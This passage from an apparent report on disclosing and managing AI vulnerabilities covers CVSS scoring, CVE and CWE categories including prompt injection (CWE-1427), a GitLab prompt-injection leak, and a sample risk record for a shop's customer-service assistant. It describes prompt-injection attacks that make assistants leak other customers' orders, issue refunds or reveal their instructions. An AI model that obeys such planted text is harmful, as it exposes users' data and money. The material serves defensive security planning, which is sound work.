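| CVSS question | Any use of the algorithm | The photo app |
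|---|---|---|
| Can the attacker act over a network? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the attack difficult? | No | No |
| Does the attacker need an account? | No | Yes, an ordinary one |
| Does a victim have to do anything? | No | No |
| Does the harm spread beyond the vulnerable part? | Yes | No |
| Loss of confidentiality | None | None |
| Loss of integrity | High | Low |
| Loss of availability | High | None |
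| Score | 10.0 | 4.3 |

CVSS turns these answers into one number for impact and another for ease of attack, and adds them. If the harm spreads, it multiplies the sum by 1.08, and it never gives more than 10. For the algorithm and the app, the calculations are

$$\min\big(10,\; 1.08 \times (5.76 + 3.89)\big) = 10.0$$

$$1.41 + 2.84 = 4.25, \text{ which rounds up to } 4.3$$

The same mathematical flaw can be anything from a nuisance to an emergency depending on the product, so an operator learns very little from a score for the algorithm. Spring and colleagues suspected that CVSS was unsuitable for such flaws and suggested a method that accounts for who has to make the decision.

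Many organisations require staff to fix any flaw with a CVE identifier within a set time. If gradient descent had a CVE identifier, they would have to break the rule, change it or stop using neural networks. If trained models had identifiers instead, every model would be released with a permanently open entry. Spring and colleagues saw some value in that, because it would warn people to think carefully before relying on a model for security.

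They concluded that the rules favoured assigning an identifier to VU#425163, CERT/CC's advisory on gradient descent. But several people at CERT/CC thought a category of weakness would suit it better, and the paper makes no final recommendation.

The programme has since concentrated on products. Its AI working group, which the security company Zafran says was formed in August 2024, presented a draft playbook in October 2025 on when AI flaws should get identifiers. According to the minutes of the CVE Board (2025), the group emphasised that most issues arise in applications of AI models, not in the models themselves. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* takes a similar position. NVIDIA has an interest in keeping models off the list because it releases its own, but the severity scores above support the same conclusion.

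The objection about open entries may also have weakened. Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* quotes a CISA official, Cerkovnik, who told a security conference that leaders should prepare to argue that "not patching something, ever, is an option". She was talking about software in general, where flaws are being reported faster than people can deal with them.

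### Weakness categories and product records

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of mistake, such as buffer overflows, without referring to particular products. By 2020 it already had a category for adversarial examples, CWE-1039, which covers automated recognition that doesn't adequately detect or handle inputs altered by an adversary. PointGuard AI's *MITRE Adds AI-Related Weaknesses to the CWE Framework* reports that a later release added CWE-1426, on checking the output of generative AI.

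Prompt injection is catalogued as CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". CIRCL's *CWE 1427* lists it under command injection, the same family of mistakes as SQL injection. According to the entry's description, a model often cannot tell which parts of a prompt are malicious. This is much closer to David C's view than the entry's name, which suggests that a developer could neutralise the input properly, as a parameterised query does.

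The boundaries of CWE-1427, the category for prompt injection, are also unclear. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* says that a different category may fit if the main mistake was trusting a third-party source, as can happen in indirect prompt injection. Two teams could reasonably put the same attack in different categories, so the number of CWE-1427 entries is a poor measure of how common prompt injection is.

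A flaw in GitLab, a service where developers store code and discuss problems, let attackers use prompt injection to obtain the contents of a private discussion. GCVE's *CWE 1427* lists the affected versions, from 16.0 up to but not including 17.6.5, with similar ranges for two later series. An administrator can compare these with the installed version and update it. GitLab could release a safe version without a model that ignores planted instructions, because it only had to stop this attack from reaching private text in its own product.

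The GitLab record also includes SSVC, the stakeholder-specific decision method that Spring and colleagues preferred to CVSS. CIRCL shows three values: no known exploitation, no easy way to automate the attack, and total technical impact. An administrator learns more from these than from a single score. A successful attack would be serious, but there is no sign of widespread exploitation.

Most recorded flaws in language-model software are ordinary software flaws. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examined security advisories for packages that work with language models, published on GitHub, a site where developers share code. The most frequent category was code injection, with 24 cases, followed by command injection and unsafe loading of stored data, with 22 each. The study found no weakness specific to language models. Developers know how to fix most of these flaws. But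 the figures may leave out some prompt injections, because a person who reports that a model's output ran as a command may record only the command injection.

Operators can also score a whole route of attack. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) does this for a system that gives clinical recommendations. It divides each attack into steps, takes most of the values for each step from a similar published flaw, and adjusts the value for difficulty. A hospital could use the scores to decide which route to close first. Their accuracy depends on how closely the published flaws resemble those in the hospital's own system.

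### Whether responsibility is moving to users

*Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that responsibility for dealing with ML flaws will shift from vendors towards users. These users are mainly the organisations that deploy a model, together with their security teams. In ordinary software, the vendor writes a patch and the user installs it. If the vendor can't or won't patch a model, the user has to decide whether to accept the risk, add protection or stop using the model.

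Vendors may leave a flaw in place for several reasons. Retraining may cost too much. OpenAI noticed a bug in the data for its model GPT-3 but decided that fixing it wasn't worth the estimated $4.6 million cost of retraining. Making a model resist one attack may also make it less accurate or easier to fool with another. Finally, a model that adapts to its owner, such as a phone's face recognition, may have flaws that exist on only one device.

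Lohn and Hoffman based this prediction on argument and did not measure who was doing the work. Later evidence supports part of it. Vendors exclude many model flaws from their disclosure policies, and developers have been inventing their own limits on agents. But several of the flaws discussed earlier are evidence against it. For example, Microsoft repaired EchoLeak on its own servers, and customers didn't have to do anything.

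The argument about individual devices is also weaker for large language models, because millions of customers may use the same model over the internet. Customers can't retrain it, examine its internals or return to a version the vendor has withdrawn. It may be more accurate to say that responsibility is split between the vendor, which controls the model and the service around it, and the customer, which controls what data, tools and people the model can reach.

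*AI Security Priorities* (2026) similarly divides incident response between the organisation that deploys AI and its provider. The organisation may have to disconnect a compromised integration, disable an application or coordinate with the provider. The provider may have to retrain the model, return to an earlier safe version, cut off access or restrict what agents can do. The agenda recommends that organisations develop playbooks for this. Kumar and colleagues listed the lack of such playbooks as a gap in 2020, so the gap seems to have persisted.

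If customers have to manage part of the risk, vendors need to give them more than a patch notice. Lohn and Hoffman want disclosures to put mitigations ahead of patches and to inform users about the risk they are accepting. The CVE Program recommends recording the relevant settings, assumptions about exposure, login requirements and dependencies. It wrote that advice for flaws that AI systems find in software, but the same details would help someone isolate a vulnerable model. A useful disclosure would tell the customer:

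- which known weakness the vendor doesn't expect to fix, and what an attacker could do with it
- which settings and connections expose it
- which mitigations the vendor has tested, against what attacks, and how often they failed
- how to reproduce the problem safely
- when the model or its tools will change
- how to switch off each function, cancel its access and reach someone during an incident

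Publishing a working attack is the most contentious item on this list. Lohn and Hoffman favour it because customers can't find ML flaws with an ordinary scan, and because attacks on models tended to be unreliable outside the laboratory. The second reason was fair for painted patterns and altered pictures, but it is less reassuring for prompt injection, where an attacker may only have to copy some text. A vendor could give customers a harmless test, such as an instruction that makes the assistant add a particular word to its answer, and keep the damaging version private until it has blocked the attack.

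### What guidance requires, and what a builder can test

Spring and colleagues called engineering guidance for ML systems "nascent" in 2020 and pointed to a 2019 document from the Software Engineering Institute, *AI Engineering: 11 Foundational Practices*. Two of the practices are to secure a system with closely integrated monitoring and mitigation, and to build it from loosely connected parts so that engineers can replace a model when threats change. Both are sensible, but neither includes a standard for judging whether a builder has done enough.

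Later documents are more specific. ETSI, a European standards body, published baseline security requirements for AI in 2025, with separate duties for developers and operators. NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework asks organisations to document the risks that remain for customers and to make someone responsible for deactivating a system that misbehaves. CISA's guidance on industrial networks covers connections and logs. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice for developers, lists the ten main risks to applications that use language models. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) notes that prompt injection is first on the 2025 list.

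A requirement is testable if a builder can name an action to try and a result that would count as failure. All five sources contain requirements of this kind, alongside others that depend on judgement:

| Guidance | Example of what it asks | A test with a clear result | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software Engineering Institute, 2019 | Use parts that engineers can replace | Replace the model with its backup and see whether the service continues | Whether the monitoring is good enough |
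| ETSI, 2025 | Protect the interface through which customers query a model | Exceed the query limit and see whether the service refuses | Whether the limit is low enough |
| NIST framework | Be able to deactivate the system | Switch it off and time how long that takes | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| CISA, industrial networks | Approve new connections and log the AI system separately | Try an unapproved connection, then look for it in the log | Whether staff rely on the AI too much |
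| OWASP, 2025 | Give the application least privilege | Try a forbidden action from the application's own account | Whether the testers tried the right attacks |

Microsoft's advice on indirect prompt injection, cited in *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, includes isolating untrusted inputs and blocking outbound data with fixed rules. A tester can check the blocking by trying to send a harmless file to a forbidden address. The advice also includes "defence in depth", which a builder can test only after turning it into particular layers. The builder then has to test each layer with the others switched off, because a strong layer may otherwise hide the failure of a weak one.

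### A record for a flaw that nobody can fix

An operator can put the essential decisions on one page. Suppose an online shop uses a language model to answer customers. The assistant can look up orders and give small refunds. The shop buys the model from a vendor and can't remove its weakness to prompt injection. Its record might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Customer-service assistant, version 4. The vendor hosts the model. |
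| Flaw | Text that the assistant reads can make it follow an attacker's instructions. No fix exists. |
| Exposed paths | Chat messages, delivery notes that customers write, product reviews, and links or images in the assistant's replies. |
| Worst outcome without protection | The assistant reveals other customers' orders, gives large refunds or sends customers to a fake payment page. |
| Workaround | The order database shows the assistant only the logged-in customer's orders. Refund software allows one refund per order, up to £30, and pays only the original card. It stops all automatic refunds at £500 a day. The assistant can't read reviews. The website removes outside links and images from its replies. Staff handle everything else. |
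| Test | From the assistant's own account, request another customer's order, a £31 refund, a second refund and a refund to a new card. The software must refuse all four. Put an outside link and an image in a reply and check that neither appears. Then check that an ordinary £10 refund still works. Repeat every week and after every update. |
| Owner | The head of customer service accepts the risk. A named security engineer maintains the controls and can switch the assistant off. |
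| Residual risk | False answers, undeserved refunds of up to £500 a day, and disclosure of the assistant's instructions. |
| Review date | 7 January 2027, or earlier if the model, its tools or its data sources change. |
| Condition for withdrawal | The assistant shows anyone another customer's order, refunds reach £500 on two days in a week, or a failed control stays broken for more than four hours. Customers then use a web form and staff answer them. |

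The daily limit lets the shop put a number on part of the residual risk. Suppose the limit resets at 9 a.m., when the engineer also reads the refund report on working days. An attack that begins just after Friday's report can continue until Monday's, so the most it can take is

$$3 \times £500 = £1{,}500$$

The refund software never reads the conversation, so the attacker's persuasiveness doesn't affect the calculation. The calculation assumes that someone reads the report on Monday, and a public holiday would add another £500.

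The shop can't calculate the risk of false answers in the same way. It could send the assistant 300 hostile messages and count how many change its answer. If none did, the shop could be about 95% confident that attacks of that kind succeed less than 1% of the time. An attacker who tries a different kind of message may do much better, so the record lists false answers as a residual risk even if the assistant passes. Customers should be able to find the returns policy on an ordinary web page that the model didn't write.

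Disclosure of the assistant's instructions is acceptable only if they contain nothing secret. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested nine ways of protecting secrets in a model's instructions. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. An ordinary program that checked the model's answers against fixed rules let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. That would suggest a true failure rate below about 0.02% if the attacks had been independent, but they weren't, because the attacker adapted over hundreds of rounds. Fixed rules can also detect a secret only in the forms their author anticipated. Most of the team work for Swept AI, which sells tools for verifying such defences. Keeping discount codes and passwords out of the instructions is simpler and safer for the shop.

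The head of customer service accepts the risk because they can weigh refunds and complaints against the cost of more staff. The engineer needs authority to withdraw the assistant without asking first, since an attack may begin at night. Both should agree on the condition for withdrawal before the assistant goes live, because once customers depend on it, the shop will have a reason to explain away warning signs.
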